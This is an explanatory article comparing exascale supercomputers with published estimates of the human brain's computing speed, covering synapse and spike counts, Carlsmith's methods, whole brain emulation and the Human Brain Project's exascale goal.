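# Computer hardware compared with the human brain: exascale machines, clusters and cloud grids

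## What is compared when a computer is measured against a brain?

People usually compare computer hardware with the human brain by the number of arithmetic operations each can perform in a second. Engineers measure a computer's speed with standard test programs. Nobody can run a test program on a brain, so researchers estimate its speed from how many cells it has, how those cells connect and how often they signal. The roboticist Hans Moravec and the inventor Ray Kurzweil based forecasts of artificial intelligence on this comparison, projecting when an affordable computer would match the brain's speed. Moravec expected suitable machines in the 2020s. Engineers have since built exascale computers, which perform at least 10^18 operations a second (a one followed by eighteen zeros). The Chinese machine LineShine became the fifth exascale computer in the supercomputer ranking that TOP500 (2026)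 publishes twice a year.

Forecasters care when a machine will first equal a stated estimate of the brain's speed, a point called hardware parity, because the date may help them predict when AI will reach human level. *Preliminary prices for human-level hardware* (Grace, 2015) explains the reasoning for AI Impacts, a research project on the future of AI, which uses "human-level hardware" to mean a machine that has reached parity and costs no more than a human worker. If the brain runs on easy algorithms, hardware is the main obstacle, and whoever first gathers enough of it and tries a little brain-like software will have something about as good as a person. If the brain depends on undiscovered algorithms, a brain's worth of hardware is close to irrelevant, because brute force could replace those algorithms only on an unimaginable scale. Grace thought most possibilities lay somewhere in between,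 which still makes parity a disproportionately likely time for human-level AI to arrive. If parity passes without human-level AI, forecasters can drop the view that hardware is overwhelmingly important, and they may have reason to expect a longer wait.

Hardware parity with the brain only hints at what a computer can do, because the computer also needs the right program. With today's methods, engineers produce that program by training, which takes far more computing than running it. One image classifier needs about 10^10 operations to label a picture and took about 10^19 to train, a billion times as many. The example comes from Carlsmith (2020), *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?*, an investigation for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy that drew on conversations with more than 30 experts.

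### Neurons, synapses and spikes

A neuron is a cell that receives signals through branching extensions called dendrites and sends them along a long fibre called the axon. Pumps in its membrane keep different concentrations of charged atoms inside and outside, which creates a voltage. When incoming signals push that voltage past a threshold, channels in the membrane open, charged atoms flow in, and the voltage briefly jumps. This jump, called a spike, travels down the axon and triggers the release of chemicals at its terminals. The chemicals cross a narrow gap and raise or lower the voltage of the next cell. The junction between the two cells is a synapse, and the typical size of its effect is its synaptic weight. Weights change with experience, and much of learning consists of such changes. The brain also signals through chemicals that drift through groups of cells and through direct electrical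 junctions between neurons, but most estimates of its computing speed start from spikes and synapses.

The usual figure of 86 billion neurons in the human brain comes from a 2009 study of four men aged 50 to 71. In *Eighty-six billion and counting*, Goriely (2024) calculated that so small a sample places the average only somewhere between 73 and 99 billion. A later study used the same counting technique on five women aged 71 to 84 and found 61 to 73 billion, which does not overlap with the men's range. Goriely found no convincing explanation for the gap. Roberto Lent, whose own group had produced the lower numbers, defended the familiar figure in *Yes, the human brain has around 86 billion neurons* (Lent, 2025). The dispute hardly matters for a comparison with computers, because the whole disputed range spans less than a factor of two and the other biological numbers are much less certain.

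Synapses are harder to count. AI Impacts' *Scale of the Human Brain* starts from studies that estimate about 1.4 × 10^14 synapses in the neocortex, the folded outer part of the brain. The neocortex makes up some 80% of the brain's volume but uses only 44% of its energy. If the number of synapses is proportional to volume, the whole brain has about 1.3 times as many as the neocortex, or 1.8 × 10^14. If it is proportional to energy use, the whole brain has about 2.3 times as many, or 3.2 × 10^14. Carlsmith used a wider range, 10^14 to 10^15. The number per neuron also varies greatly around the average, from only a handful in the most common type to as many as 200,000 in one large type in the cerebellum.

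Popular accounts give neuron firing rates of up to 200 spikes a second, but AI Impacts' *Neuron firing rates in humans* estimates an average of 0.1 to 2. Part of the discrepancy arises because researchers' instruments tend to miss neurons that rarely fire. Perhaps 90% of neurons are nearly silent, so direct recordings may overstate the average about tenfold.

The brain's energy budget is better evidence of how often neurons fire. After each spike, a neuron must pump charged atoms back across its membrane. Physiologists can estimate how much energy this takes, and the neocortex has a limited supply. From these constraints, the neuroscientist Peter Lennie calculated that the average cortical neuron fires 0.16 times a second. AI Impacts made a rough extrapolation to the whole brain by assuming that energy use rises with volume and firing rate, which gives an average of 0.8 × 0.16 / 0.44, or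 about 0.29 spikes a second. Lennie's work also makes much higher rates hard to believe, because he calculated that an average of 1.8 spikes a second would take more energy than the entire brain normally uses. Several older estimates of the brain's computing speed assumed 10 or even 100 spikes a second, which by itself raises the result tenfold or more.

### What a computer's speed means

The basic unit for the computer is the floating-point operation, or FLOP. One FLOP is a single addition, subtraction, multiplication or division of two numbers stored in a form like scientific notation, as significant digits and an exponent. FLOP/s is the number of these operations per second. A petaFLOP/s is 10^15 FLOP/s, and an exaFLOP/s is 10^18 FLOP/s.

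A FLOP also has a precision, the number of bits (binary digits) that the machine uses for each number. Scientific programs commonly use 64 bits, enough for about sixteen decimal digits. AI programs can work with 16 or 8, and an 8-bit number can take only 256 different values. Chips with circuits for low precision do many more of these less precise operations per second, so the ranking of machines can depend on the precision chosen. At 64 bits, LineShine reaches 2.198 exaFLOP/s and the American machine El Capitan reaches 1.809. On a mixed-precision test that approximates the arithmetic of AI training, Tom's Hardware reported, El Capitan reaches 16.7 exaFLOP/s and LineShine 7.92. One study that Carlsmith cites found that a synapse stores at least 4.7 bits, and Carlsmith guessed that 8-bit arithmetic would be adequate for brain-like work. If so, the 64-bit scores in the headlines understate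 how much of that work these machines could do.

A computer's peak speed is the rate it would reach if every arithmetic unit were busy at every tick of the clock, and its sustained speed is the rate it reaches on a real program. TOP500 (2026) lists LineShine's theoretical peak as 2.736 exaFLOP/s, of which the machine sustained about 80% on High Performance Linpack (HPL), the test used for the ranking. HPL solves one enormous system of equations, a task that suits supercomputers well. Another test, High Performance Conjugate Gradient (HPCG), does little arithmetic on each number, so the machine spends most of its time waiting for data. LineShine also ranks first on HPCG, and Xinhua's *Chinese supercomputer LineShine retains top spot in latest TOP500 ranking* (2026) reports its score as 22.00 petaFLOP/s, a hundredth of its HPL result.

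A processor's arithmetic units have to wait when memory can't supply numbers fast enough. Cozma (2026), in *TOP500 at ISC'26*, reported that the processor in LineShine can reach 60.3 × 10^12 FLOP/s at 64 bits and has 32 gigabytes of fast memory in the same package. Memory capacity limits how many numbers the processor can keep at hand, and memory bandwidth is the number of bytes it can read or write per second. A 64-bit number takes up eight bytes, so if this processor fetched two new numbers for each addition, it would have to read nearly 10^15 bytes per second to keep its arithmetic units busy. Programs come near peak speed only when they use each number many times after fetching it.

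LineShine's core count implies about 45,000 of these processors, which must exchange results over network links that are even slower than memory. Computer scientists measure this kind of traffic separately, in traversed edges per second (TEPS), and AI Impacts' *Brain performance in TEPS* applies the measure to brains. Carlsmith assumed sufficient memory and communication in order to isolate the arithmetic, and warned that a FLOP/s estimate therefore doesn't show which actual computers would suffice.

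Large machines also differ in how their processors connect. A supercomputer is designed to use all its processors on a single calculation. A cluster is a set of computers in one place that share a fast network and can work on one problem. Most modern supercomputers are clusters in this sense, and ITPro (2026) calls LineShine a cluster. A cloud service rents out computers in its owner's data centres, usually to many customers at once. A volunteer grid is made up of scattered computers lent by their owners and connected over the ordinary internet.

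### Three meanings of "matching the brain"

Someone who says that a computer matches the brain may mean that it performs as many operations, that it could simulate the brain's biology, or that it has enough computing power for the tasks people do. The same machine can meet one of these standards and fall far short of another.

"Operation" has no fixed meaning in a brain, so even the comparison that sounds most straightforward, an equal count of operations, depends on what is counted. Far more channels open and close in the brain's membranes each second than spikes arrive at its synapses, and a researcher who counts only spikes has to justify leaving out the channels. The count must then be converted to FLOP/s. If 10^14 synapses each receive one spike a second, there are 10^14 biological events a second, and the researcher still has to decide how many floating-point operations each event represents.

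The simplest choice is to count one operation each time a spike arrives at a synapse, because the computer only adds the synaptic weight to the voltage of the receiving cell. But the effect of a real spike rises and fades over some milliseconds, and the engineer Rahul Sarpeshkar allowed 40 operations for that alone. Carlsmith used a higher figure of 100 to leave room for other complications. Some simulations update every synapse at fixed intervals, say a thousand times a second, whether or not a spike has arrived.

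| What someone counts | Events per second | Operations per event | Result in FLOP/s |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spikes at synapses, as simple additions | 10^14 | 1 | 10^14 |
| Spikes at synapses, with allowance for complications | 10^14 | 100 | 10^16 |
| Updates of every synapse each millisecond | 10^17 | 1 | 10^17 |

The answers differ a thousandfold across the rows, although the brain is the same in each. Choices like these help explain why the published figures in AI Impacts' *Brain performance in FLOPS* range from 10^12 to 10^28.

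Carlsmith applied the same counting method to a chip whose speed is known. The V100, a graphics chip that was common in AI work at the time, has about 2 × 10^10 transistors and a clock that ticks about 10^9 times a second. Counting one operation per transistor per tick gives 2 × 10^19 FLOP/s, but the chip performs about 10^14, so the count is too high by a factor of 200,000. Counts of synaptic events could also overestimate the brain's computation. They could instead underestimate it if dendrites or the molecular machinery at synapses do a lot of computing that one operation per spike leaves out.

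Simulating the brain's biology is a different task, and the computing power it needs depends on how much biological detail is included. A very simple model of a neuron, which adds up its inputs and fires at a threshold, takes roughly 5,000 to 13,000 FLOP/s. The classic Hodgkin-Huxley model, which follows the flow of charged atoms through the membrane, takes about a million. Modelling proteins and single molecules takes vastly more. The right level of detail depends on the purpose, since a simulation for testing drugs has to include chemistry that a simulation for solving equations could omit. Carlsmith looked for a principled level of detail that would yield a single figure and did not find one. Simulating a system can also take far more computing power than doing the same useful work directly. A computer that modelled every transistor in a V100 chip would need vastly more computing power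 than the chip itself to deliver the same results.

The last meaning is enough computing power to do the tasks people do. Carlsmith defined a task by its inputs and outputs, so the machine need not be conscious or resemble a brain in any way. One of his examples is reading a paper submitted to the journal *Nature* and, within a week, writing a review as good as the average referee's.

To explain how the brain can serve as evidence here, he compared the problem to building a brick bridge when the only bridge in sight is made of steel. An engineer can study the steel bridge and work out that 100,000 bricks would surely do the same job, but a cleverer design might need far fewer. Asking how many bricks the steel bridge is "equivalent" to is hardly a proper question. Similarly, a brain estimate of this type gives an amount of computation that should suffice, given the right program, and the true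 minimum may be much lower. Forecasters would most like to know how many FLOP/s the first human-built systems to do these tasks will use, which depends on what engineers manage to find as well as on the brain.

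## How much computation does the human brain perform?

Published estimates of the brain's computing speed fall roughly into two groups. Estimates of how much computation would be enough to perform the tasks people do are usually between 10^12 and 10^17 FLOP/s. Estimates for simulating the brain's biology in software are 10^18 FLOP/s or more, and they rise steeply as the simulation becomes more detailed. Carlsmith used four methods to estimate the computation needed for the tasks. He judged it more likely than not that 10^15 FLOP/s is enough, given the right program, and put the chance that the tasks require more than 10^21 FLOP/s at below 10%.

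### Counting spikes at synapses

Most estimates multiply the number of synapses by the number of signals each one handles per second. In 1999, Kurzweil assumed 100 trillion synapses, each performing 200 calculations a second, for a total of 2 × 10^16. In 2005 he gave about 10^16, reasoning that a synapse needs five milliseconds to reset. That reset time allows at most 200 signals a second, but the average neuron fires far less often. At AI Impacts' average of 0.29 spikes a second, Kurzweil's 100 trillion synapses would handle only about 3 × 10^13 signals a second.

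Carlsmith found nine estimates of this type, published between 1989 and 2017, ranging from about 10^12 to 10^17 FLOP/s. They differ mainly in their assumed synapse counts and firing rates. Their agreement isn't independent confirmation, because they share a basic approach and would all be wrong if it were. One of the lowest comes from the nanotechnology researcher Robert Freitas, who multiplied 10^10 neurons by 1,000 synapses and 10 spikes a second to get 10^14 bits a second. He then divided by 64, the number of bits a supercomputer uses to represent each number, to get roughly 10^12 FLOP/s. Counting a whole FLOP for each spike would make the result 64 times higher.

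Carlsmith called his version the mechanistic method. It starts from the same multiplication, which covers signals at synapses, and adds the computation needed to determine when each neuron fires, for learning, and for any other signalling in the brain. He assumed 10^14 to 10^15 synapses, each receiving 0.1 to 1 spikes a second, for a total of 10^13 to 10^15 spikes a second. At 1 to 100 FLOPs per spike, that makes 10^13 to 10^17 FLOP/s for synaptic signalling.

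Simulating when neurons fire can take roughly as much computation as simulating synapses. The brain has thousands of synapses for every neuron, but a computer has to do work at a synapse only when a spike arrives, perhaps once a second or less, whereas most simulations recalculate the state of every neuron at each time step, often a thousand times a second. A very simple threshold rule, applied to 10^11 neurons every 10 milliseconds, takes 10^13 FLOP/s. A model by the neuroscientist Eugene Izhikevich, which reproduces many of the firing patterns of real neurons, needs 13 FLOPs per neuron per millisecond, or about 10^15 FLOP/s for the whole brain. The more detailed Hodgkin-Huxley model needs about 10^17 FLOP/s.

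Carlsmith thought the Hodgkin-Huxley model was more complex than the tasks require, partly because simpler models predict the firing of real neurons fairly well. In one review, such models predicted 60 to 82% of the predictable spikes in pyramidal neurons, the main type of cell in the cortex. However, the experimenters kept the cells in a dish and injected current straight into the cell body, which bypasses whatever computing the dendrites do.

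The computation needed for learning is harder to estimate because neuroscientists don't agree on how the brain learns. Under the classic Hebbian rules, a synapse grows stronger or weaker depending on the activity of the two cells it joins, and each update takes perhaps 3 to 5 FLOPs. Gradient descent, the method engineers use to train artificial networks, takes about twice as much computation as running a network that doesn't learn. Ordinary signalling uses more than half of the neocortex's energy, so if computation is roughly proportional to energy use, learning can't need much more computation than signalling does. Carlsmith concluded that 1 to 100 FLOPs per spike would cover learning too, but he counted it among his largest uncertainties. The neuroscientist Konrad Kording suggested to him that the brain may also learn by adjusting its ion channels, which far outnumber its synapses.

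The brain's other signals probably add little computation. A neuron may have to fire about 400 times to release one packet of a neuropeptide, a type of chemical that drifts through groups of cells. Non-neuronal cells are about as numerous as neurons, but each uses only about 3% as much energy. The argument is weaker for the direct electrical junctions between neurons, which pass signals continuously. A simulation might update each junction a thousand times a second, so the junctions would add little computation only if they were about a thousand times rarer than chemical synapses. Carlsmith discounted them mostly because experts treat them as minor.

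The following calculation uses central values of 2.5 × 10^14 synapses (the middle of AI Impacts' range), 0.29 spikes a second and 86 billion neurons.

| Component | Calculation | FLOP/s |
|---|---|---|
| Signals at synapses | 2.5 × 10^14 × 0.29 × 1 FLOP | 7 × 10^13 |
| Learning | 2.5 × 10^14 × 0.29 × 10 FLOPs | 7 × 10^14 |
| Firing decisions (Izhikevich model) | 8.6 × 10^10 × 13,000 FLOP/s | 1.1 × 10^15 |
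| Total | | 1.9 × 10^15 |

The choice of neuron model affects the total more than any of the biological counts does. Doubling the number of synapses raises the total by about 40%, while replacing Izhikevich's model with Hodgkin-Huxley raises it more than fiftyfold, to about 10^17. The calculation assumes that neurons with many synapses fire as often as those with few, which nobody has established.

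### How much a neuron computes before it fires

The machine-learning researcher Tim Dettmers argued in 2015 for a far higher figure, 1.075 × 10^21 FLOP/s. That is nearly two million times the speed he gave for the fastest computer of July 2013 on practical work. His estimate includes computation in the dendrites and other mechanisms that a count of spikes leaves out. Dendrites can combine their inputs in complicated ways and produce spikes of their own, whereas simple models treat them as wires that carry signals to the cell body. In one set of measurements in living animals, dendrites spiked five to ten times as often as the cell bodies did. Spikes use a lot of energy, so this many of them are probably useful to the brain.

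A later experiment by Beniaguev and colleagues (2020), which Carlsmith analysed, produced a similar figure for the whole brain. The researchers trained an artificial network to predict, millisecond by millisecond, the output of a detailed computer model of one cortical neuron. The network needed seven layers and performs about 10 million multiply-and-add steps per millisecond, which makes 2 × 10^10 FLOP/s for one neuron and about 2 × 10^21 FLOP/s for 10^11 neurons. Most of the difficulty came from NMDA receptors. When the researchers removed the effects of these receptors from the neuron model, a much smaller network with a single hidden layer was enough.

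Beniaguev and colleagues pointed out that the size of their network is an upper limit on the neuron's complexity, because a smaller network might do as well. They also required the network to match the exact timing of individual spikes, and the brain may not depend on such precision. In addition, the computation needed to predict a system is not the same as the useful computation the system does. For example, meteorologists need a supercomputer to predict a hurricane, even though the hurricane couldn't be used as one. The researchers proposed testing the neuron directly by teaching a living one a task that their network can do, such as recognising handwritten digits. Success would be strong evidence for the higher estimates.

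Dario Amodei, then a technical adviser to Open Philanthropy, also gave a general reason to expect dendrites to add less. They branch like a tree, which limits how many separate operations they can perform on their inputs. If a neuron adds up 1,000 inputs, at one FLOP each, and applies a threshold function that takes 10 FLOPs, the total is 1,010. If the inputs are split among ten branches, and each branch applies its own 10-FLOP function before passing on its result, the total rises only to 1,120. Even with a separate branch for every input, the total would be about eleven times the original at most.

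This argument works only if the computer already does some work for every input at every time step. If it instead does work only when a spike arrives, a neuron with 1,000 synapses might receive just one spike per millisecond. Updating a hundred dendritic branches every millisecond would then take hundreds of times as much computation as the synapses. Carlsmith called dendrites probably the largest source of uncertainty about firing decisions, but gave the estimates near 10^21 little weight on their own.

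### Scaling up from part of the brain

Researchers can avoid these questions about mechanism by taking a part of the brain whose job a computer can already do, measuring how much computation the computer needs, and scaling up. Carlsmith called this the functional method. Moravec applied it to the retina, the sheet of nerve tissue at the back of the eye, which sends its results to the brain along about a million fibres. He assumed that each fibre reports an edge or a movement in one patch of the scene. From his work on robot vision, he knew that detecting either takes a computer about 100 calculations. People can't tell images apart when they arrive faster than about ten a second, so he allowed ten detections a second for each fibre:

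10^6 fibres × 100 calculations × 10 per second = 10^9 calculations per second

Moravec estimated that the brain weighs 75,000 times as much as the retina, rounded this to 100,000, and arrived at 10^14 calculations per second for the whole brain. These calculations were not necessarily floating-point operations, so converting them to FLOP/s gives only an approximate figure.

The result depends heavily on how the estimate is scaled from the retina to the whole brain. Moravec put the retina's weight at 0.02 grams, while Sarpeshkar put it at 0.4 grams, which makes the brain only about 4,000 times heavier than the retina and cuts the estimate to 4 × 10^12. Scaling by the number of neurons gives 10^12 to 10^13, and scaling by synapses gives 10^14 to 10^15. The neuroscientist Anders Sandberg preferred scaling by neurons, because eye and brain tissue differ in structure. Moravec replied that the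 retina's neurons are unusually small and tightly packed, so scaling by neurons would understate the complexity of the rest of the brain.

Moravec also left out much of what the retina does. It anticipates where moving objects will be, signals when an expected flash fails to appear, and adapts to changes in light. Researchers have since trained artificial networks to predict the retina's spikes. Carlsmith used two of these networks to estimate 10^13 and 10^14 FLOP/s for the retina alone. The higher figure equals Moravec's estimate for the whole brain. Scaled up to the whole brain, Carlsmith's figures give 10^16 to 10^20 FLOP/s. He treated this as weak evidence for higher figures, since he was unsure how such networks would scale to a million fibres and suspected that they use far more computation than the retina's tasks require.

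Another estimate compares the visual cortex, the part of the neocortex that processes signals from the eyes, with an image classifier. EfficientNet-B2, a classifier designed to save computation, needs about 10^9 FLOPs per picture, or 10^10 FLOP/s at the roughly ten images a second that people can recognise. Carlsmith's middle guesses were that this kind of recognition uses 1% of the visual cortex's capacity and that a classifier would have to be a hundred times larger to match people fully, which raises the requirement to 10^12 FLOP/s. The visual cortex contains perhaps 1 to 10% of the brain's neurons, so 1% of it is 0.01 to 0.1% of the brain. Dividing 10^12 FLOP/s by that share gives 10^15 to 10^16 FLOP/s for the whole brain, and his other guesses extend the range to between 10^13 and 3 × 10^17. He called his guesses for both the percentage and the classifier's size very made-up. He likened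 estimating the percentage to asking what fraction of a horse's legs a wheelbarrow automates, and doubted that it had a true value.

The engineer Eric Drexler (2019) made similar comparisons with other AI systems. The speech recogniser Deep Speech 2 handled English and Mandarin about as accurately as people, using 10^9 FLOP/s. If speech recognition takes up more than 0.1% of the brain, the whole brain would be equivalent to less than 10^12 FLOP/s. Google's translation system of the time used about 10^11 FLOP/s to translate one sentence a second. If translation takes up 1% of the brain, the whole brain would be equivalent to about 10^13 FLOP/s. Drexler concluded that a machine with 10^15 FLOP/s exceeds the brain's basic functional capacity, probably by a factor of 10 to 1,000. His figures also depend on guesses about how much of the brain each task uses, but those guesses would have to be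 far too high to overturn his conclusion.

### Limits from energy and communication

Physics sets a rough upper limit on how much the brain can compute. By Landauer's principle, erasing one bit of information releases at least k × T × ln 2 of energy as heat, where k is Boltzmann's constant and T is the absolute temperature. At the brain's temperature of about 310 kelvin, that is 3 × 10^-21 joules. The brain runs on roughly 20 watts, or 20 joules a second, so it can erase at most 7 × 10^21 bits a second. When an ordinary computer multiplies two 8-bit numbers, it turns 16 bits into 8, erasing at least 8. An ideal computer of this type with the brain's power and temperature could therefore do about 10^21 operations a second. Current multiplier circuit designs erase at least 512 bits per 8-bit multiplication, which would lower the limit to 10^19.

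The brain could in principle get around this ceiling by keeping enough information to run each step backwards, so that it never has to erase anything. No known law of physics forbids this, but Carlsmith thought it very unlikely, because the parts of the brain that scientists understand waste a great deal of energy. A single cortical spike uses 10^10 to 10^11 times k × T, and one molecule of ATP, the brain's main fuel, releases about 25 times k × T. The computer scientist Paul Christiano, another of Open Philanthropy's advisers, was very confident that the brain needs at least ten ATP molecules to do work worth one FLOP. The brain uses at most about 2 × 10^20 ATP molecules a second, so its computation would be equivalent to less than 2 × 10^19 FLOP/s.

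Dettmers's figure of 10^21 FLOP/s is hard to accept as a measure of useful work, because the brain would have to perform about five FLOPs for every molecule of ATP it uses, even though one spike takes billions of molecules.

The last method estimates the brain's computation from how fast it moves information. Christiano estimated that the brain sends about 10^9 bytes a second over long distances and 10^11 to nearby neurons. The V100 graphics chip exceeds both, with 3 × 10^11 bytes a second to other chips and 10^12 to and from its own memory. If evolution and the chip's engineers balanced communication against arithmetic about equally well, the brain should perform no more than the chip's 10^14 FLOP/s. AI Impacts used similar reasoning, starting from a count of signals between neurons, and obtained about 10^16 to 3 × 10^17 FLOP/s. The two results differ by a factor of at least 100, and Carlsmith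 put little weight on either.

### How Carlsmith settled on 10^15

In reaching his conclusion, Carlsmith gave the most weight to the mechanistic range of 10^13 to 10^17, whose midpoint on a logarithmic scale is 10^15. He listed many ways the true requirement could be higher, including finer timing and more complicated learning. Neurons in an owl's hearing system, for example, respond to differences of less than ten microseconds, a hundred times finer than the usual time step in a simulation.

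He found the reasons to expect a lower requirement more persuasive. Neurons are unreliable, so the brain uses many of them to represent one quantity, which a computer could store once. In one study, the activity of local networks with thousands of neurons varied along only about ten independent dimensions. Evolution also had to build the brain from slow cells that grow from the inside, within tight limits on energy and volume, constraints that human engineers don't face.

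All of this is the judgement of one person, Carlsmith, who trained in philosophy. He warned that the experts who agreed to talk to him may have leaned towards low figures. Some of them would not rule out much higher ones.

### Copying the biology

Whole brain emulation is the project of building a computer model that reproduces a brain's internal workings, as well as its behaviour. Sandberg and the philosopher Nick Bostrom estimated in 2008 how much computation this would take at different levels of detail. AI Impacts gives their figures for the three levels that participants in their workshop considered most plausible:

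| Level of detail | What the model follows | FLOP/s |
|---|---|---|
| Spiking neural network | The firing of neurons and the strength of their connections | 10^18 |
| Electrophysiology | Voltages, currents and ion channels throughout each cell | 10^22 |
| Metabolome | Concentrations of chemicals inside and around the cells | 10^25 |

*Whole Brain Emulation: A Roadmap*, by Sandberg and Bostrom, gives rough estimates ranging from 10^15 FLOP/s for a model of whole populations of neurons to 10^43 FLOP/s for the random behaviour of single molecules. It lists 10^18 FLOP/s for a spiking neural network, but Carlsmith noticed that this figure doesn't fit the method behind the rest of the list. The inputs were 10^15 components, 10 FLOPs for each component per time step, and 1,000 time steps a second, which multiply to 10^19 FLOP/s.

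The estimate of 10^22 operations per second for an electrophysiological simulation exceeds the number of bits the brain could erase each second with its energy supply. Much of the simulation's arithmetic would go into describing what ions do on their own as they cross a membrane.

No one yet knows how much biological detail a brain model needs. *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025) lists this among the field's central unsolved questions and says that the importance of specific proteins, electrical junctions, non-neuronal cells and drifting chemical signals remains poorly understood. Better recordings would help, but no technique has simultaneously captured every spike from more than 90% of the neurons in any animal's brain. The report recommends first studying worms, young zebrafish and fruit flies in full detail to find out which features a model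 can omit. Researchers have had a map of the 302 neurons of the worm *C. elegans* since 1986, and their models of the worm now reproduce specific behaviours.

Even complete data about the brain might not settle how much computation it performs. In 2017 the neuroscientists Eric Jonas and Konrad Kording tried standard methods of brain research on a simulated 6502 microprocessor, an old chip whose every part they could observe and alter. They found interesting patterns in its activity, but the patterns did not show how the chip processes information.

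### Why the estimates run from 10^12 to 10^28

The published estimates that AI Impacts collected span sixteen powers of ten, too wide a range for them all to be estimates of the same quantity. Much of the spread comes from whether researchers estimate the computation needed to do the brain's tasks or to copy its biology, and most of the rest comes from how much detail they include. For example, Henry Markram, who led large projects to simulate brain tissue, estimated 10^18 FLOP/s for a very detailed simulation of the brain, and in 2018 he gave about 4 × 10^29 FLOP/s for a simulation at the level of molecules.

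| Source | Aim | Basis | FLOP/s |
|---|---|---|---|
| Freitas | Tasks | Spikes, counted as bits | 10^12 |
| Moravec | Tasks | Retina, scaled by weight | 10^14 |
| Drexler | Tasks | Speech, translation and vision systems | Below 10^15 |
| Carlsmith | Tasks | Four methods, mainly spikes and neuron models | 10^15 |
| Kurzweil | Tasks | Synapses at their maximum rate | 10^16 |
| Sandberg and Bostrom | Copying | Spiking network | 10^18 |
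| Dettmers | Computation inside neurons | Dendrites and other mechanisms | 10^21 |
| Sandberg and Bostrom | Copying | Electrophysiology | 10^22 |
| Sandberg and Bostrom | Copying | Metabolome | 10^25 |

The estimates also vary in quality. AI Impacts did not review the ones it collected, and said some don't look credible even at first sight. A forecaster who wants to know when computers could do human work should therefore set aside the estimates of what copying a brain would take, instead of averaging all the published numbers.

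### Is FLOP/s the right unit for a brain?

Some critics reject estimates of the brain's computation in FLOP/s, because a brain has no floating-point circuits, no central clock and no fixed precision. A commenter on AI Impacts' page gave the example of three large molecules surrounded by a couple of thousand small ones. Simulating their chemistry in real time takes a very powerful computer, yet the molecules do less meaningful computing than a Z80, a simple 1970s processor that a cheap modern chip can imitate perfectly. By this argument, the FLOP/s needed to simulate something are a poor measure of how much computing it does.

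A person who multiplies two ten-digit numbers in their head uses an enormous number of spikes to do what a computer does in one operation. But the brain can use physical processes directly, which gives it some advantages. For example, two electrical currents add when they meet in a wire, without an adding circuit. Multiplying two currents takes 4 to 8 transistors, while multiplying two 8-bit numbers digitally takes about 3,000.

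Carlsmith replies that his estimates don't require the brain to perform FLOPs or anything like them. He assumed only that a computer with enough FLOP/s could do the same tasks, and estimated how many would be enough. If cells easily carry out some process that takes a digital computer many operations, the estimate has to be larger, but it is still meaningful.

If the reply is right, the estimates describe how much computing power a machine would need to do the brain's tasks, but they don't measure the brain itself. Strictly speaking, nobody can say that a brain runs at 10^15 FLOP/s. Engineers could prove that 10^15 FLOP/s is enough for the brain's tasks by building a machine of that speed that does them. A failed attempt would prove much less, because the program might be at fault.

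## Do exascale machines exceed the estimates for the brain?

By the usual estimates, the fastest exascale machine does at least 20 times as much arithmetic per second as human tasks should require. It is only about twice as fast as needed to simulate the brain as a network of spiking neurons, and thousands of times too slow for a simulation that follows the voltages inside each cell. The popular claim that an exascale computer equals a brain comes mainly from researchers who were planning brain simulations.

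### How exascale became the target

In November 2009 a team at IBM announced that it had simulated a network of simple spiking neurons on Dawn, a supercomputer in California. The network was about 4.5% of the size of the human cerebral cortex and ran at 1/83 of real time on a machine that provided 0.5 petaFLOP/s, as the team's leader, Dharmendra Modha (2009), reported in *Archives for 2009*. He concluded that a full-sized cortex in real time would take more than 1 exaFLOP/s. Extending the trend in supercomputer speeds by ten years, he expected such a simulation to become possible in 2019. Scaling up the team's own run gives nearly the same requirement:

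0.5 × 10^15 FLOP/s × 83 ÷ 0.045 ≈ 9 × 10^17 FLOP/s

This figure is the size of machine that IBM's program would have needed, including all the time its processors spent waiting, so it is weak evidence of how much computation a brain performs. It also depends on the slowdown used. In the same announcement, Modha also gave a slowdown of 100 to 1,000, which would raise the requirement to between 10^18 and 10^19 FLOP/s. The figure covers only the cortex, while most of the brain's neurons are in the cerebellum. Berkeley Lab (2009), which took part in the work, repeated the figure of more than an exaflop and described it as a thousand times the capability of the fastest supercomputers then running.

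Henry Markram wanted to simulate the brain in far more detail, and he settled on the same class of machine. New Atlas' *Scientist predicts functional artificial brain in 10 years* reported in 2009 that he predicted a working artificial brain within ten years. He later coordinated the Human Brain Project, a large European research programme. One of the four goals in its October 2010 funding proposal was to design and build an exascale supercomputer.

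Markram (2012) expected exascale machines around 2020. He wrote that petascale machines could model the 200 million neurons of a rat's brain in cellular detail, but that modeling the human brain, which he said has 89 billion neurons, would need an exascale machine. He added that even an exascale machine could not simulate the brain's molecules. He suggested in the text that the first human simulations could run by the end of the decade, although the accompanying chart gave 2023 as the date for simulating a complete human brain.

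Modha and Markram both named an exascale machine, but for very different models. Sandberg and Bostrom's estimates for those levels of detail are 10^18 and 10^22 FLOP/s, a ten-thousandfold difference. An exaFLOP/s divided among 89 billion neurons gives each about 11 million FLOP/s. That is enough to run the Hodgkin-Huxley equations in real time for about ten patches of membrane, but a model that follows a neuron's branching shape may divide it into hundreds. An exascale machine might still run Markram's model, but much more slowly than a real brain. A commentator in Scientific American noted that the two men agreed on 2019, and thought the result would at best be like the brain of a baby, or of someone psychotic.

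By 2013 the general press was reporting the target. The European Commission had selected the project for up to €1.19 billion in funding over ten years, and The Register's *Euro boffins plan supercomputer to SIMULATE HUMAN BRAIN* (2013) described the money as paying for a computer that could simulate the human brain. In *Mapping the Human Brain with Supercomputers*, Markram (2014) still expected that by 2020 machines would be powerful enough for a first attempt at reconstructing the whole brain.

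The Human Brain Project planned to put its main computer at the Jülich Supercomputing Centre in Germany. Bernd Mohr, who worked there, said in *The Human Brain Project Will Push the Boundaries of Supercomputing* that most suppliers' plans pointed to exascale machines in about 2021-22. He doubted that these machines would suit brain simulation without further research, partly because they would need much more memory.

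The Human Brain Project ended in 2023. In *Human Brain Project 10 Years Assessment*, Pipa, Chiappalone and colleagues (2024) put its EU funding at €607 million and described its specific objective as a shared digital infrastructure for brain research. The achievements they list include a detailed brain atlas and simulation software that doctors are testing in a clinical trial for epilepsy, but no exascale computer. In 2021, two of the project's leading scientists wrote that brain research would ultimately need exascale computing, according to Medical Xpress' *Human Brain Project* (2021).

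### When the machines arrived

The first exascale machine on the TOP500 list was Frontier, at Oak Ridge National Laboratory in Tennessee, which scored 1.102 exaFLOP/s in 2022. Modha's date of 2019 was three years too early, and other forecasts from 2009 that named 2018 were four years too early. The suppliers' plans that Mohr cited were right. China reportedly had two exascale machines running by 2023, but neither is on the list, so the first exascale machine may have come somewhat earlier than Frontier.

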